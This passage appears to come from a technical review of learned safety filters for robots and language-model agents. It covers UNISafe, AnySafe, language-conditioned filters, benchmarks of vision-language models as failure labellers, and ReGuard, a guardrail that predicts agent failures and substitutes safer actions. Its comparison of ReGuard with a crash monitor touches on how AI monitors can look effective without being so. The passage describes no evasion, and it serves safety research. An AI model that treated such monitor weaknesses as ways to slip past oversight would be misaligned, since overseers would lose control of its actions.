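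Their remedy, UNISafe, counts high uncertainty as failure, as Dyna-SAuR does, but works with camera images. Several networks predict the next latent state, and each also estimates how much random noise to expect. The uncertainty $u$ measures how far their predictions disagree beyond that noise. The new margin is

$$\tilde g(z,u)=\min\big\{g(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state looks like a failure or if the model is too unsure how the robot would get there.

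Seo and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out recordings so that new recordings of the same kind will rarely exceed it. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of unfamiliar dangers that the filter misses. Calibrating the filter to limit those misses would require examples of such dangers.

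How well the filter detects unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold $\epsilon$. In one test, the car trained on 1,000 drives that never entered the failure region. The calibrated filter correctly identified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter identified to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

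| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with random noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Counting uncertainty as failure reduced failures by a third, but the filter replaced five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. The last row shows why the type of uncertainty matters. More data can reduce the model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar movement, but it cannot remove random noise, so a filter that treats noise as danger stays too cautious.

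Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and fewer ended in collapse with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures alone. They acknowledge that the world model can still be wrong in familiar situations, where its low uncertainty gives no warning.

### An example image as the failure set

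All these filters have a fixed failure set. If a robot has to keep objects out of one corner of a table today and another corner tomorrow, it needs a second filter. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, instead let the user supply an image of the unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. The margin is

$$g(z;z_c)=\kappa-\operatorname{sim}(z,z_c),$$

where $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image, $\operatorname{sim}$ measures similarity and $\kappa$ is now a threshold. Any scene too similar to the image counts as a failure. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random image from the recordings and treats it as the one to avoid, so a single critic learns to handle many possible failure sets.

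Two images can be alike in many ways, and the designer has to decide which matter. When the filter for a simulated car used the world model's own measure of similarity, it labelled 48% of unsafe states safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an extra network on pairs of images so that similarity reflected the distance between the car's positions. This reduced that error rate to 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for a filter trained on one fixed failure region.

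When a user supplies an image to mark a failure region, the designer's training labels determine which features of the image count. For example, a user may supply a photograph of a stained tablecloth out of concern about the stain, but a network trained to compare object positions will not detect stains.

The user also has to set a similarity threshold. Agrawal and colleagues set theirs using pairs of images labelled as alike or different. When "alike" meant that the car's positions were within 0.3 m of each other, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38 m with the filter. When it meant within 0.5 m, the average was 0.57 m. Both averages include a small added safety margin.

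On a real table, a robot arm swept chocolates with a brush while the filter kept the chocolates away from the places shown in the users' images. In replays of 30 sweeps that had come close to these places, the chocolates were within the threshold distance less than 2% of the time. The filter also detected a forbidden place between two training regions, which three separate fixed filters missed. However, the filter relies on the user's image resembling something in the world model's recordings, and the similarity network needed 300 recordings with labelled object positions.

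### A sentence as the failure set

A sentence is easier to supply than a photograph, but current robot models may not follow a safety instruction added to their task. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) told $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model, not to hit or grasp any object. It still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

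A separate safety filter therefore takes the sentence as input. Part of $\pi_{0.5}$ turns the camera images, the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and a constraint such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle" into one latent state. A safety critic then evaluates whether each action is safe under that constraint. If an action is unsafe, the filter checks many alternatives and picks the one closest to the original action that the critic classifies as safe.

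A simulator assigns the failure labels by measuring the distance between the robot and the objects named in the sentence. The sentence therefore selects one of several failure sets that the designers have already defined by distance.

In simulation, the robot had to move a block or wipe up dirt while avoiding the named objects. Its basic controller ignored them.

| Task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
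|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping up dirt | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

In the wiping task, success is the share of dirt removed. The filter prevented some collisions but greatly reduced task success, and almost half the block-moving runs still ended in a collision. With exact object positions, the collision rate fell to 48% in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the block-moving task, so poor vision is not the only problem.

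To check whether the filter followed the sentence or avoided everything, Tabbara and colleagues placed two objects in each scene and named only one. They then steered the robot towards each object in separate runs. A perfect filter would never let the robot hit the named object and always let it touch the other.

| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|---|
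| Moving a block | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping up dirt | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping up dirt | New | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects, the filter clearly distinguished between them. With new objects in the block-moving task, it barely did.

In a third task, the robot had to stack coloured blocks in a prescribed order. The filter guided it to the right blocks in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four. "Failure" in this task meant only that the gripper was not close to the named block, so the task tested whether the filter followed instructions more than whether it prevented accidents.

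In one variant, the instruction mentioned a cube of a certain colour, but both candidate objects were cylinders. The filter still guided the robot to the cylinder of that colour in 64% of runs. A user might want this, or might prefer the robot to stop because the instruction does not match the scene. Tabbara and colleagues note that the right response depends on what the user intended.

A filter can also be shared between robots. In *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), a single filter learned to keep four types of two-armed simulated robots away from an obstacle. It reduced their average collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8%. In five experiments that each left a different one of the five robot types out of the training data, the collision rate on the omitted type averaged 49.8%. On one of these, the Piper, the collision rate increased from 51.6% to 56.0%. The designers again defined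 failure by distance.

### Can a vision-language model label failures?

Some sentences, such as "Do not leave the cup unstable", cannot be expressed as a distance or another simple formula, so a designer might ask a vision-language model to label the images. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on simulated scenes in which a robot had to leave certain objects undisturbed. The tests used 500 single images, 500 pairs in which the model had to pick the safer image, and 276 clips of ten images each.

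| Model | Failures recognised, single images | Non-failures recognised, single images | Safer image chosen | Failures recognised, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% | 51.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 5.8% |
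| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% | 54.4% | 23.3% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% | 50.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

Half the single images showed failures, so a model that never reported a failure was still right 50% of the time. Gemini had the best overall accuracy on these images, 75.8%, but missed 43.6% of failures. Clips did not help, as Gemini's overall accuracy on them was 54.7%, while answering "failure" every time would have scored about 68%.

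Part of the problem was basic perception. Gemini correctly identified the object in the gripper 74% of the time, and no other model scored much above 50%. These figures are for models available by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

A filter trained on such labels would inherit both kinds of error. If the labelling model regularly labels a toppled bottle safe, the critic learns that toppling it, and every movement that leads there, is harmless. False alarms matter too, because failures are usually much rarer than in the test. If 1% of 10,000 images show a failure, a model with Gemini's error rates would correctly flag about 56 of those failures and wrongly flag about 475 harmless images. The safety value depends on the lowest margin along the robot's path, so one false failure can make an otherwise safe route look unsafe. This is why Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter on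 simulator distances instead.

The quadrotor's designers could check their failure set by reading two altitudes, but a designer who relies on images or sentences has no formula to read. That designer must rely on testing to check that the labels are correct, the recordings cover the relevant dangers, and the model interprets the user's words correctly. The uncertainty measure in UNISafe helps with gaps in the recordings, but it cannot detect a wrong label or a misunderstood sentence.

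### Failure sets for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to AI agents that read and write text. Most guardrails for such agents classify a proposed output as safe or unsafe and block it if it is unsafe. But refusing to act can also cause harm, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, therefore predicts whether an action will lead to failure and, if so, replaces it with a safer one.

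ReGuard receives a text description of the true state, such as a car's position and heading or the contents of a shopping cart, and a language model turns that description into a latent state. Failure depends on real outcomes rather than on the wording of the agent's output. In the driving task, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In the shopping task, it is the budget minus the total price of the cart. A simulator calculates these numbers, so nobody has to label text.

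Pandya and colleagues used the safety Bellman equation to train a small language model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For the driving task, they used the reach-avoid version, which also requires the car to reach its goal. A language model normally scores every possible next word or word fragment by how well it fits. After this training, each score instead estimates how safe the outcome will be. If even the best score is negative, the guardrail predicts that failure is unavoidable.

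The driving agent chose between steering left, steering right and going straight on a simulated track with two obstacles. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
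| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because its method uses the same small model as ReGuard but replaces measured outcomes with another model's judgments. The GPT models were not trained on this track, so their results show little about what they could learn.

ReGuard also supervised other language models as they drove. Pandya and colleagues compared it with a monitor trained only to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the monitor raised an alarm. A moving car can't stop instantly. Adding a recovery policy barely increased the number of successful drives because the alarm came too late, as it did for the car whose safety rule covered only the next step.

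The shopping task shows that a digital agent can also reach a state where failure is unavoidable. The agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains five items at $30 and three at $15. Removing all five expensive items leaves $45. If the agent removes a $15 item first, the cheapest cart it can still reach costs $60, so it will fail even though it has four removals left.

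ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without safety training. GPT-4o also stayed within the budget for seven, without special training. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that ReGuard improves shopping.

In the last task, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard had been told the correct steering action in each case, so the task tested only how well it could persuade the driver. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who listened only to urgent advice.

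ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and it overestimates its ability to recover. In the driving test, it recognised only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed. It also needs a simulator that reports harmful outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. Adding up the prices in a cart is easy, but to score the harm from a leaked document, someone would have to decide how much each disclosure matters.
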